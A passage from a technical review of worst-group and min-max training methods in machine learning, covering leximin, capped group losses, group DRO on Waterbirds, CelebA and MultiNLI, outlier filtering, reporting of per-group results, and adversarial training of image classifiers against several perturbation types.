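Exact leximin uses only the first model, since any use of the second raises the worst error above 0.500. If the developers overestimate the lowest possible worst error by 0.001 and accept anything up to 0.501, the second-largest error is smallest when they use each model half the time. Group 2's error then halves, and group 3's rises from 0 to 0.25. Estimation errors of 0.001 are unavoidable in practice, because with 1,000 cases in a group, the standard error of an error rate near 0.5 is about 0.016.

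Diana and colleagues therefore count a model as approximately leximin if some set of small errors in the limits would let it pass. Under this definition, they can prove that a model approximately leximin on the training data is also approximately leximin on new data, given enough cases from every group. But the first model and the even mixture both pass, so developers can't use the definition to choose between them, even though the choice matters a lot to groups 2 and 3.

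A direct limit on the second-largest error is hard to train with, because a mixture of two acceptable models can be unacceptable. Suppose one model has errors of 0.5 and 0 in two groups, and another has 0 and 0.5. Each has a second-largest error of 0, but an even mixture has an error of 0.25 in both groups, so its second-largest error is 0.25. Diana and colleagues instead limit the sum of the two largest errors, then the sum of the three largest, and so on. For exact solutions this gives the same result as leximin, and mixtures of acceptable models stay acceptable. Each limit applies to every set of groups of a given size, and the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of groups, but sorting the errors is enough to find the set that exceeds its limit most. Training then puts extra weight on the groups in that set.

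### Capping every group's loss

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers breaks ties by the average. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, minimise the average loss while keeping every group's loss at or below a cap $\gamma$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_g p_g L_g(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_g(\theta) \le \gamma \ \text{ for every } g.$$

When the cap is set to the lowest achievable worst-group loss, the solution is a min-max model that is also Pareto optimal, so no group's loss can be reduced without increasing another's. This holds because any model that dominated it would also meet the cap and have a lower average loss. Raising the cap then shows how much the average loss falls as the worst-group loss is allowed to rise.

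Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each group the weight $p_g + \lambda_g$, where the extra weight $\lambda_g$ starts at zero.
2. Train a model that minimises the weighted loss.
3. Raise $\lambda_g$ for groups above the cap and lower it for groups below the cap, in proportion to the distance from the cap, but never let it fall below zero.
4. Repeat many times. To make a prediction, choose one of the trained models at random.

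A group below the cap always keeps its ordinary weight $p_g$, which prevents it from being neglected. In the example with groups A, B and C, training with a cap of 1 would bring C's loss to 0 and leave A's and B's at 1.

At the solution, the extra weight $\lambda_g$ is also approximately the rate at which the average loss would rise if developers tightened the cap for group $g$. If $\lambda_g = 0$, tightening that cap slightly would have almost no effect on the average loss.

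Choosing a model at random can give two patients with identical records different predictions. For squared error, developers can instead average the models' predictions, which never increases any group's loss. Averaging does not guarantee this for classification errors.

The guarantees also require a lot of computation. For 10 groups and an accuracy of 0.01, the bound for plain min-max training is about 11,500 rounds, and each round trains a model to completion. For the capped version, the bound is 360,000 rounds even at a looser accuracy of 0.1. These are worst-case limits, not typical running times. The proofs assume that each round finds the best model for the current weights, which is possible for linear regression but not for most classifiers. For classification, Diana and colleagues train on a smooth substitute for the error rate and describe the method as a heuristic.

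Caps make the instability that affects leximin easier to see, but they do not remove it. Suppose groups 1, 2 and 3 in the unstable example make up 40%, 50% and 10% of the cases. The average error is 0.450 with a cap of 0.500, 0.350 with a cap of 0.501, and 0.251 with a cap of 0.502. A developer who tries several caps will notice the sudden drop and can check which groups it affects. Raising the cap can never increase the lowest achievable average error, whereas slightly relaxing leximin's first limit can sharply increase the third-largest loss.

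### Reading a trade-off curve

With groups A and B, whose losses are $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta+1)^2$, the whole curve can be worked out by hand. If B makes up 90% of the cases, the average objective gives A a loss of 3.24. Lower caps have these effects:

| Cap | Loss at A (10%) | Loss at B (90%) | Average loss | Rise at B per unit of fall at A, since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.24 | 3.24 | 0.04 | 0.36 | |
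| 2.56 | 2.56 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 1.96 | 1.96 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 1.44 | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Early improvements for A raise B's loss less, per unit of improvement, than later ones do. The full min-max solution lowers A's loss by 2.24 and raises B's by 0.96, but just over half of A's improvement (1.28) can be had while raising B's loss by only 0.32. The same pattern holds generally for convex losses. It also holds for mixtures of models, because developers can reach any point on the line between two models' group losses by choosing between the models at random.

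Diana and colleagues traced such curves on real data. In one experiment, they predicted violent crime rates in 1,594 American communities, grouped by their largest racial group. Min-max training reduced the largest group error to just under 0.02. Three groups ended with almost equal errors. The error for mostly white communities ended slightly lower, but it had started at 0.005, so it rose several-fold. In the paper's text, the starting error for mostly black communities is 0.3, which may be a misprint for 0.03. The standard version of this dataset scales crime rates to between 0 and 1, so guessing 0.5 for every community would give a squared error of at most 0.25. It is therefore uncertain how much mostly black communities gained.

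Caps can also apply to one type of error. In the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, a false positive is a prediction that someone will reoffend when they do not. Plain min-max training is useless here, because a model that predicts that nobody will reoffend has no false positives in any group. With a cap, developers can choose a point in between:

| Highest false-positive rate in any group | Overall error |
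|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.44 |

Without a cap, the highest false-positive rate was about 0.37. Lowering it from 0.05 to zero added five percentage points to the overall error. The trade-off curve was nearly convex, so earlier reductions added less error per point. Overall error also doesn't show what kind of mistake replaces the false positives. A model that never predicts reoffending has no false positives but misses everyone who reoffends, so developers who cap one type of error should also report the other type for each group.

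### The price of the last step

The intensive care experiment of Martinez and colleagues shows how much of a large trade-off comes from going all the way to the min-max solution. Their method searches for group weights instead of setting a cap. It trains a model on the current weights and finds the groups whose loss is at or above the lowest worst loss so far. It then shifts some weight to those groups, in equal shares, and trains again. The shifts get smaller while the lowest worst loss isn't improving, and larger again after it improves. If every group starts with some weight, no weight reaches zero. Each model is then Pareto optimal, provided training finds the exact minimum of the weighted loss, which is how the method avoids what they call unnecessary harm.

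They also trained a "balanced" model that sampled all eight groups equally often. The figures are percentages of correct predictions:

| Training | Average over patients | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average objective | 89.5 | 61.9 | 19.0 |
| Balanced groups | 79.4 | 77.5 | 66.8 |
| Min-max | 76.2 | 78.3 | 72.6 |

Balancing the groups raised the worst-off group's accuracy by 47.8 points and lowered average accuracy by 10.1, or about 0.2 points for each point gained. Moving from the balanced model to the min-max model raised the worst-off group's accuracy by another 5.8 points and lowered average accuracy by 3.2, or about 0.55 points for each point gained. The second step therefore lost more than twice as much average accuracy per point gained, and it provided only about a tenth of the total gain.

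It is uncertain how much average accuracy the last step loses per point of worst-group accuracy gained, because worst-group accuracy varied by about two points between the five random divisions of the data. If the divisions were independent, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1 point.

Percentages also don't show how many people are affected. A fall of 3.2 points means 32 more wrong predictions per 1,000 patients. The groups ranged from 0.4% to 57% of the patients. In a group with 1% of the patients, a gain of 5.8 points means less than one extra correct prediction per 1,000 patients overall. Developers might still want that gain, for example if mistakes in that group are much more dangerous, but they need both figures to decide.

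The last step made a still worse trade-off in another of their experiments, on photographs of seven types of skin lesion, with each type as a group. Performance was measured by the Brier score, where lower is better. Balancing cut the worst type's score from 1.38 to 0.64 and raised the average over all pictures from 0.31 to 0.41. Min-max training cut the worst score by a further 0.08, to 0.56, but raised the average over all pictures by the same amount, to 0.49. The average of the seven types' scores also rose, from 0.42 to 0.46, although that change is within the variation between runs.

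Min-max training sometimes barely helps the worst-off group. On census data with four groups defined by gender and ethnicity, logistic regression classified 80.6% of the worst group correctly with both average and min-max training.

A developer who compares only the average and min-max models won't see whether a less extreme model already gives the worst-off group most of what it could gain. Training a balanced model would show this, and it takes little compute.

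### When equalising errors helps nobody

Developers sometimes require equal error rates, which can make other groups worse off without helping the worst-off group. Philosophers call this levelling down. Diana and colleagues compared a min-max model with one that equalised errors, using data on bicycle rentals in Seoul grouped by season. The only difference was that the equal-error model had higher errors in winter and autumn, matching those in the other two seasons.

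Equalising did more damage on the COMPAS data, where the groups were defined by race and by sex. Under the min-max model, the groups' errors were between 0.295 and about 0.325. Under the equalising model, they were all between 0.38 and 0.39, so even the group with the highest error under min-max training was worse off, by at least 0.055. These figures come from the training data, so they don't measure how well the models would predict for new defendants.

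The groups could have had equal errors at a lower level. Martinez and colleagues point out that developers can start from a min-max model and worsen its predictions for the better-off groups until their errors match the worst group's. On the COMPAS data, this would give every group an error of about 0.325, if the model had access to each defendant's group membership. The rest of the increase came from the equalising algorithm or from the limited set of models it could use.

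On intensive care data, Martinez and colleagues adjusted their min-max model's predictions after training to make accuracy more equal across groups. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 17.1 to 11.4 percentage points because predictions got worse for the better-off groups. Average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.4%, and the worst group's accuracy fell from 72.6% to 72.0%.

### Choosing a point on the curve

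The experiments of Martinez, Diana and their colleagues date from 2020 and 2021. Since then, researchers have mostly looked for better ways to choose among the models that lie between the average and min-max solutions.

Xu and Dolatabadi (2025), in *A Flexible Fairness Framework with Surrogate Loss Reweighting for Addressing Sociodemographic Disparities*, replace the loss $\ell$ on each case with

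$$\frac{(1+\ell)^{1+\beta}}{1+\beta}.$$

A higher $\beta$ makes large losses count for more, and each group can have its own $\beta$. The method was tested on the census data, with people who have doctorates as one group, and on COMPAS, with men and women as the groups. With $\beta = 2$ for both groups, average accuracy was higher than with either average or min-max training. Worst-group accuracy was higher than with average training and slightly lower than with min-max training.

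This suggests that a compromise can work well, but the method provides less control than a cap because no value of $\beta$ guarantees a particular limit on a group's loss. The power also applies to single cases, so a very high $\beta$, like a large positive tilt, favours the worst single case rather than the worst group. The higher average accuracy is hard to interpret, since average training should already do well on that measure. Part of the difference could come from tuning.

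Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, let developers choose any measure of unfairness and then look for the Pareto optimal model that does best on it. Their method, BADR, solves two nested problems. The inner problem fits a model to a given set of group weights, and the outer one adjusts the weights to reduce unfairness. Refitting the model after every adjustment would be slow, so their version for large datasets alternates three small updates:

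1. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss.
2. Update an estimate of how unfairness would change if the model shifted.
3. Use that estimate to adjust the group weights.

Their comparison with fairness penalties, a common approach that adds the unfairness measure to the average loss, shows most clearly why such a method is needed. On three sets of employment data, with men and women as groups, the penalties led to models well away from the Pareto optimal ones, so some other model would have given both groups a lower loss.

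A further experiment compared BADR with other ways of weighting groups on 102 census datasets, again with men and women as the groups. It measured unfairness by how differently a model treats people from different groups who have similar outcomes.

| Training | Test accuracy | Test unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each group | 76.4% | 0.343 |
| Min-max | 76.3% | 0.337 |
| BADR | 76.3% | 0.295 |

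BADR reduced unfairness by about 13% compared with min-max training, with almost no drop in accuracy. However, these results are averages over datasets and don't include separate losses for men and women, so they don't show whether either group's loss rose. BADR also protects the worst-off group only if the chosen fairness measure does. If the measure is the gap between groups, a model with a smaller gap can have a higher worst-group loss, and with three or more groups this can happen even among Pareto optimal models.

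Tanji and colleagues also state that every min-max solution is Pareto optimal if the group losses are convex. Groups A, B and C are a counterexample. All three losses are convex, but the min-max solution $\theta = 0$ and $\varphi = 0$ leaves C's loss at 0.81, when it could be lower without raising A's or B's. The statement is true if every group's loss curves upwards in every direction, as it does in their experiments, where each loss includes a penalty on large parameters.

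The penalty makes the statement true but doesn't necessarily help group C. Suppose we add $0.005\,(\theta^2 + \varphi^2)$ to each loss. The only min-max solution is then $\theta = 0$ and $\varphi = 0$, because any other value of $\varphi$ would increase the penalty for A and B. Setting $\varphi = 0.9$ would remove all of C's prediction error, but it would also add 0.004 to A's and B's penalised losses, even though their predictions wouldn't change. Developers can avoid this problem by leaving the penalty out when they compare groups, or by setting the cap slightly above its minimum.

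In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) provide a different kind of benchmark for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. They compare the decision-maker's benefit with a fairness score, which can be the benefit to the worst-off group. They prove that if each group can have its own rule, the best trade-offs come from thresholds on the predicted probability of success. Developers can therefore find the curve of best trade-offs by trying combinations of thresholds, then see how far below it an existing system lies. On census income data, a 2022 method for training fair classifiers fell short of the estimated curve even where fairness had no influence, so poor training accounted for part of what it appeared to give up for fairness.

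This curve shows the trade-off between the decision-maker's interests and fairness, not between one group and another, so it can hide serious harm to a group. In one of their simulated examples, two groups are eligible for a treatment that saves sick patients but harms healthy ones. When the goal is to equalise the average benefit, some rules on the best curve favour people in one group who are less likely to be sick over those who are more likely to be. These rules are Pareto optimal in benefit and equality, although they withhold treatment from the patients in that group who need it most. Plotting each group's results separately would reveal the problem.

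### Studies in which the methods did not help

These methods assume that training on a group's errors will reduce them, but it doesn't always. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), Pfohl and colleagues used hospital records from Stanford and two public intensive care datasets to compare worst-group methods with ordinary training. With few exceptions, no method performed better for the patient groups than ordinary training on all the data.

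One of those collections, MIMIC-III, also supplied the intensive care data in which Martinez and colleagues found a large gain for the worst-off group. They used outcome to define groups, which may explain much of the contrast, since a model could reduce its errors on patients who died just by predicting death more often. Reweighting offers no such easy correction when groups are defined only by characteristics such as age or sex. If the errors in those groups come from noisy records or too few cases, changing the weights adds no information, and developers may do better to collect more or better data.

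Results from image recognition were worse. Zietlow and colleagues examined published fairness methods for this task in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022). *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) reports that most of these methods narrowed the gaps between groups by lowering average recall for every group. Recall is the share of true cases that a model finds, so lower recall in a medical test would mean missing more disease in all groups.

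A likely reason is that none of the methods measured group errors on held-out data (data kept out of training). A large image model can fit its training pictures perfectly, so every group's training error approaches zero. Training error is then not a reliable way to tell which group is worst off or whether a change has helped that group. Developers of large models therefore need to set aside enough cases from each group to measure its error during training, and a separate set for the final test.

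### What to report

A report on a min-max model should give the results for every group before and after the change, not just the worst and average results. The "before" model should be an ordinary one trained on the same data with equal care in tuning. Suppose the developers from the hospital example replace Model 1 with Model 2 and test both on the same 1,000 patients. If the losses are error rates, the report might look like this (the counts are invented):

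| Hospital | Patients | Errors before | Errors after | Newly wrong | Newly right | Change in error rate, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 80 | 160 | 100 | 20 | +10 points (7 to 13) |
| B | 100 | 20 | 25 | 11 | 6 | +5 points (−3 to 13) |
| C | 100 | 60 | 40 | 5 | 25 | −20 points (−30 to −10) |

The table shows that C improved while A got worse, with 65 more errors in total. The columns for newly wrong and newly right predictions show how many patients the change affected. They also allow a more precise interval than two separate error rates would, because both models were tested on the same patients.

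The intervals reflect only the choice of test patients. Retraining the models with other random seeds and data splits would show how much the results depend on chance in training. This matters most for small groups. Xu and Dolatabadi's census test set has only 181 people with doctorates, so an accuracy near 70% in that group has a margin of about seven points either way. Differences of one or two points between methods mean little in a group that small.

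Reporting only the worst group's error rate can mislead even if each group's measurement is unbiased. Suppose ten groups all have a true error rate of 20%, and developers test 100 cases from each. By chance alone, the highest of the ten measured rates will be about 26% on average. Which group is worst can also change between training and testing. In an experiment on detecting attacks in internet traffic, Diana and colleagues found the highest training error, 0.22%, in one type of connection and the highest test error, 0.29%, in another.

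Developers should also publish results for several caps, or at least for a balanced model between the average and min-max ones, to show whether protecting the other groups slightly more would have harmed the worst-off group much. Where a group's interval is wide, the report should not describe the group as unharmed. Hospital B's results are compatible with anything from a small improvement to a 13-point rise in its error rate. Narrowing its margin of error from eight points to two would take about 1,600 test patients instead of 100.

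## Trade-offs in training for shifted data and adversarial attacks

Groups can also be the conditions that produce data, or ways of attacking a model. Researchers can separate the causes of harm more easily in these cases, because they often build the data or attacks themselves and know which patterns hold in every group. But a large network can fit its training data perfectly, and one group's loss may then rise only on new data.

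### Spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in most training cases but fails in some groups. In the waterbird dataset, for example, a network can classify birds by the background instead of the bird itself. Sagawa and colleagues defined each group by a label and a misleading feature, such as waterbirds on land, and used the same approach on two other datasets.

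The CelebA task was to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men, so a network can use gender as a shortcut. The MultiNLI task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "no" and "never". The smallest group is the 1,521 of 206,175 pairs that contain such a word even though the second sentence follows from the first.

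The table gives test accuracy as a percentage, after tuning each method. "Equal weights" means sampling every group equally often.

| Dataset | Average accuracy: average objective | Equal weights | Group DRO | Worst-group accuracy: average objective | Equal weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
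| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Group DRO made large gains in worst-group accuracy with only a small loss in average accuracy. For each point gained in the worst group, average accuracy fell by 0.13 points on Waterbirds, 0.05 on CelebA and 0.12 on MultiNLI.

It is unclear how much of this fall comes from an unavoidable conflict between groups. The bird determines the label in Waterbirds, so a network that recognised every bird would do well on all four groups. But when the bird is hard to make out, the background is evidence of its type. Using that evidence improves accuracy on waterbirds on water but reduces it on waterbirds on land, and no model can avoid this trade-off. The averages do not show how many images have hard-to-recognise birds, or which of the other groups lost accuracy.

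On MultiNLI, equal weights gave lower average and worst-group accuracy than the average objective. Group DRO had about the same average accuracy as equal weights but raised worst-group accuracy by 12.9 points, so the worst group's low accuracy was avoidable. Sagawa and colleagues think the fixed weights made the network fit the rare group very closely at the expense of the others. This is a mild form of neglect because the other groups keep some weight, though too little. Group DRO can move weight back to them once the rare group's loss has fallen.

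### Networks that fit all their training data

The two objectives differ only if the network leaves some training errors. Losses are never negative, so if the average training loss is $\bar L$ and group $g$ has a share $p_g$ of the cases, then

$$L_g \le \frac{\bar L}{p_g}.$$

Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training pictures, so if the average loss over all pictures is 0.0001, the average loss on this group is at most 0.0086. As the overall average approaches zero, so does every group's loss. A network with zero loss on every picture minimises both the largest group loss and every weighted average of the group losses.

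Sagawa and colleagues first trained their networks with standard settings until the training loss had almost vanished. Accuracy on the training data was at least 99% in every group under both objectives, but accuracy on new data was much lower in the worst group:

| Dataset | Worst-group test accuracy: average objective | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 |
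| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 |

They describe the two objectives as performing similarly, which is true of CelebA and MultiNLI but not Waterbirds, where group DRO led by 17 points. A likely reason for the gap is that many networks fit the training data perfectly, and the group weights can still influence which one training finds.

None of the warning signs of overshoot, neglect or true conflict would appear in these training losses, because every group's loss ends near zero.

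Regularisation restores the difference between the objectives by preventing a perfect fit. Sagawa and colleagues used two kinds. One adds a penalty on large parameters to the loss, and the other, early stopping, ends training after a small number of passes over the data. The network then has to leave some errors, and the objective influences which groups they fall on. With a strong penalty, the results were:

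| Dataset | Objective | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Average, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average | 35.7 | 21.3 | 95.7 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 97.5 | 84.6 | 96.6 |
| CelebA | Average | 40.4 | 37.8 | 95.8 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 93.4 | 86.7 | 93.5 |

On Waterbirds, group DRO also had higher average accuracy, so there was no trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy at this penalty. However, the comparison overstates group DRO's advantage, because the penalty itself cut worst-group accuracy under the average objective from 60.0% to 21.3%. When a network trained on the average objective can't fit every example, its errors fall in the smallest group, where they add least to the average. Group DRO's gain was therefore 63 points at this penalty, compared with 28 points when each method had its own best settings.

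On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty did not. With early stopping, group DRO reached 77.7% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 66.0% for the average objective, but its average accuracy was 1.4 points lower.

### Why small groups do worse on new data

Training loss predicts loss on new cases less reliably for a small group than for a large one, because chance and memorisation affect a small group's training loss more. In the Waterbirds model trained with the strong penalty and group DRO, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new pictures than in training for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest.

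Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an allowance to each group's training loss before taking the maximum:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left[L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right].$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training cases in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C = 2$, a group of 56 cases gets an allowance of 0.27 and a group of 3,500 gets 0.03. The small group's loss then has to fall well below the large group's before the two losses are equal with their allowances added.

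On Waterbirds, adding the allowance set by $C$ raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%, a loss of about half a point in average accuracy for each point gained in the worst group. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 1.1 points and average accuracy fell by 0.1. With $C = 4$ on Waterbirds, the allowance was too large, so small groups did better but large ones did worse. This harm comes from a wrong guess about how each group will do on new data, so developers can reduce it by tuning $C$ on held-out cases from every group.

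Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, deal with unreliable group data in another way. For each training case, their method searches for a nearby input that gives a higher loss, after subtracting a penalty for the distance moved. It then applies group DRO to these penalised losses. This protects against changes within a group, such as a hospital's patients becoming older, as well as changes in the mix of groups. But the version for neural networks uses the same penalty for every group, so it does not automatically allow for greater uncertainty in a small one. The search also further raises the loss on mislabelled cases, which could shift training towards groups with bad labels.

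### Outliers in worst-case training

Outliers are cases that do not follow the pattern of the rest, often because their labels are wrong. They do the most damage when developers do not know the groups and train on the individual cases with the highest losses. If a share $\epsilon$ of the data is mislabelled, and all of these cases are among the share $\alpha$ with the highest losses, then $\epsilon/\alpha$ of the cases the model trains on are mislabelled. For example, if 2% of all cases are mislabelled and the model trains on the 10% with the highest losses, a fifth of its training cases have wrong labels.

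The earlier COMPAS tests, in which wrong labels made two worst-case methods unreliable, fit this explanation. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) also tested the reverse by removing likely outliers from the original data. In each of five rounds, they trained a network on the average objective and removed the 200 cases with the highest loss. The worst-case methods then performed well and stably on the remaining 4,049 cases.

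The cleaning removed a fifth of the original data, probably including some people who were correctly labelled but hard to predict. The test with added wrong labels is stronger evidence because the researchers knew which labels were wrong.

The worst-case methods seem to have neglected real groups by giving too much weight to outliers. Overshoot is an unlikely cause, because on the original data their training and test losses fell steadily while their accuracy jumped up and down.

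Zhai and colleagues' remedy drops a small share of cases with the highest losses from each training batch and applies worst-case training to the rest. On COMPAS, this raised average accuracy from 68.5% to 69.4% and worst-group accuracy from 68.2% to 69.1%. Some of the earlier harm was therefore avoidable. Average training reached 69.3% and 68.8%, so the gain over it was small.

The trade-off is much larger on CelebA. With 16 overlapping groups, training on the worst cases raised worst-group accuracy from 53.9% to 66.4% but cut average accuracy by almost as much, from 95.0% to 82.8%. Dropping the highest losses raised worst-group accuracy further, to 72.2%. Group DRO lost far less average accuracy on the same photographs, although its groups and network were different. One plausible reason is that group DRO uses the group labels, while the other method treats every badly fitted picture as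 a possible sign of a failing group.

The filter did not always improve both average and worst-group accuracy, although Zhai and colleagues state that it does so consistently. With the other worst-case method they tested on CelebA, average accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.2%, and worst-group accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. Both changes are within the margins of error.

Filtering out high-loss examples can also lead to neglect of a small group. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the pictures. If its losses are the highest, a filter that drops the 1% of each batch with the highest losses can remove nearly all of it. In the experiments, worst-group accuracy peaked when the filter dropped 0.5% and fell when it dropped much more. Developers can't choose how much to drop from the losses alone, because a mislabelled case and a case from a badly served minority both have a high loss.

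*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that nobody has proved that the filtering algorithm converges, and shows that it can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) proposes a smooth form of robust training but acknowledges that it still tends to give outliers too much weight, so it adds its own filter.

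Even under group DRO, a few wrong labels can matter in a small group. In a group of 56 cases, five wrong labels with a loss of 5 each add about 0.45 to the group's average loss, which could make it the largest of any group.

### When new groups appear after training

Min-max training prepares a model for any mixture of the groups in the training data, but not for a group it has never seen. Liu and colleagues studied this problem with product and film reviews, treating each reviewer as a group and testing on new reviewers. On Amazon reviews, a model trained to minimise average loss predicted the right star rating for 71.9% of the test reviews. Its accuracy was 53.3% for the reviewer at the tenth percentile and 12.0% for the worst of the 1,334 reviewers. With 75 reviews each, chance alone would put the worst reviewer at about 55%, so the model's accuracy does vary between reviewers.

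The worst reviewer in training may have little in common with the worst one in the test set, so Liu and colleagues' ranking method trains on several poor groups at once. After each pass over the data, the group with rank $r$, counting from the least accurate, gets the weight

$$\frac{\log_2(C+2)}{\log_2(r+2)}$$

if $r$ is no larger than a cutoff $C$, and a weight of 1 otherwise. With a cutoff of 10 and ranks that start at 0, the worst group gets a weight of 3.6, the next 2.3 and the next 1.8. All other groups keep at least their ordinary weight, so this method guards against neglect much better than the hard maximum does.

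They also use a ranked sum of the worst groups' losses to choose between trained models, which makes the choice depend less on one unusual reviewer. They report better results on new groups than several rival methods, including group DRO. These results support spreading weight over several groups when the test groups are unknown, but they don't show whether the reviewers truly conflict.

### Training against several attacks

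An adversarial attack makes a small change to an input so that a model misclassifies it. The usual defence, adversarial training, attacks each training image and trains the model on the altered version. Types of attack differ in which changes they allow. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can change every pixel, but none by more than a set amount. An $\ell_1$ attack limits the total size of the changes, so it can alter a few pixels a lot. An $\ell_2$ attack limits the square root of the sum of squared changes, which is a constraint between the other two. Each type of attack can be treated as a group, with the model's error under that attack as the group's loss.

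*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that robustness to one attack can conflict with robustness to another. In a simplified version of its example, the label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features are each slightly correlated with it. A small $\ell_\infty$ attack can reverse the correlations of all the weak features but hardly affects the strong one. An $\ell_1$ attack can flip the strong feature but is too small to change all the weak ones.

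Suppose an $\ell_\infty$ attack reverses the weak features of cases labelled 1. The altered cases look exactly like cases labelled −1 after an $\ell_1$ attack has flipped their strong feature. Any answer that is right for one set is wrong for the other, so a classifier's accuracies against the two attacks always add up to 100%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% against the $\ell_\infty$ attack and 5% against the $\ell_1$ attack. The highest possible worst-case accuracy is 50%, which a model can reach by giving the same answer to every input. Compared with the strong-feature classifier, a model that is optimal under the min-max objective therefore loses 45 percentage points against the $\ell_\infty$ attack and only reaches chance performance against the $\ell_1$ attack.

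In this example, the conflict holds for every classifier, however large. But Tramèr and Boneh note that the example is far simpler than real data, so it does not prove that attacks on real images must conflict.

They then compared two objectives for training on real images. The first averages the loss over all attack types, and the second uses whichever attack has the highest loss on each image. The second is stricter than minimising the error of the worst attack type. If one attack fools a model on half the images and another fools it on the other half, each has an error of 50%, but an opponent who can choose the attack for each image fools it on all of them.

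*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) added a third method, multi steepest descent. Worst-attack training runs each attack separately to the end and picks the strongest. Multi steepest descent builds a single attack by trying one move of each type at every step and keeping the move that raises the loss most, so it can find harmful changes that the separate attacks miss.

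The table gives accuracy as a percentage on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). The last column gives accuracy against an attacker who picks the best attack for each image. The two studies used different attacks and networks, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

| Study and dataset | Training | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Best attack per image |
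|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh, MNIST | Average of attacks | 76.7 | 58.3 | 53.9 | 49.9 |
| | Worst attack | 71.7 | 56.0 | 62.6 | 52.4 |
| Tramèr and Boneh, CIFAR10 | Average of attacks | 64.1 | – | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| | Worst attack | 65.7 | – | 62.5 | 61.1 |
| Maini and colleagues, MNIST | Average of attacks | 65.2 | 60.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| | Worst attack | 51.0 | 61.9 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| | Multi steepest descent | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 58.4 |
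| Maini and colleagues, CIFAR10 | Average of attacks | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| | Worst attack | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| | Multi steepest descent | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

On MNIST, worst-attack training strengthened the weakest defence, which was against $\ell_1$ attacks, but weakened the defence against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. In Maini and colleagues' test, the $\ell_\infty$ figure fell by 14.2 points. Most of this fall was avoidable rather than the result of a true conflict between the two defences, because multi steepest descent did better than worst-attack training against all three attacks on both datasets.

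On CIFAR10, Maini and colleagues' worst-attack training did worse than average training even on its own objective. Its accuracy was 5.7 points lower against the strongest attack on each image and 14.6 points lower against $\ell_1$ attacks.

Any remaining conflict between the attacks seems small. On CIFAR10, multi steepest descent was 5.5 points more accurate than average training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. It was 0.7 and 1.0 points less accurate against the other two, but those losses are within the error of a test on 1,000 images. Accuracy on unaltered images fell more, from 84.6% to 81.1%. Developers who care about ordinary use should treat unaltered images as another group.

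Part of the avoidable harm on MNIST comes from measuring the losses poorly. Most attacks follow the gradient to find a harmful change, and a network can learn to make the gradient useless to them without becoming robust. One of Tramèr and Boneh's networks was 66.9% accurate against an $\ell_1$ attack that used gradients but only 15.0% accurate against one that did not. If training uses only the weaker attack, the measured $\ell_1$ loss is low and the weight goes to other attacks, even though the true $\ell_1$ loss may be the largest.

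Performance also depends on tuning. On MNIST, worst-attack training exceeded 40% accuracy against all attacks in only a tenth of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried, while multi steepest descent exceeded 50% in about 40% of them. The CIFAR10 results do not show whether neglect, overshoot or poor settings were responsible.

Even the best of Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR10 networks trained on both attacks did worse than networks trained on one. The network trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks reached 71.0% accuracy against them, and the one trained only on $\ell_1$ attacks reached 66.2% against those, compared with 65.7% and 62.5% for worst-attack training. But the networks trained on both attacks had 100% training accuracy, so the shortfall appeared only on new images, as with Waterbirds under standard settings. More varied training images might reduce it, so it isn't clear evidence of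 a true conflict between resisting one attack and resisting the other.

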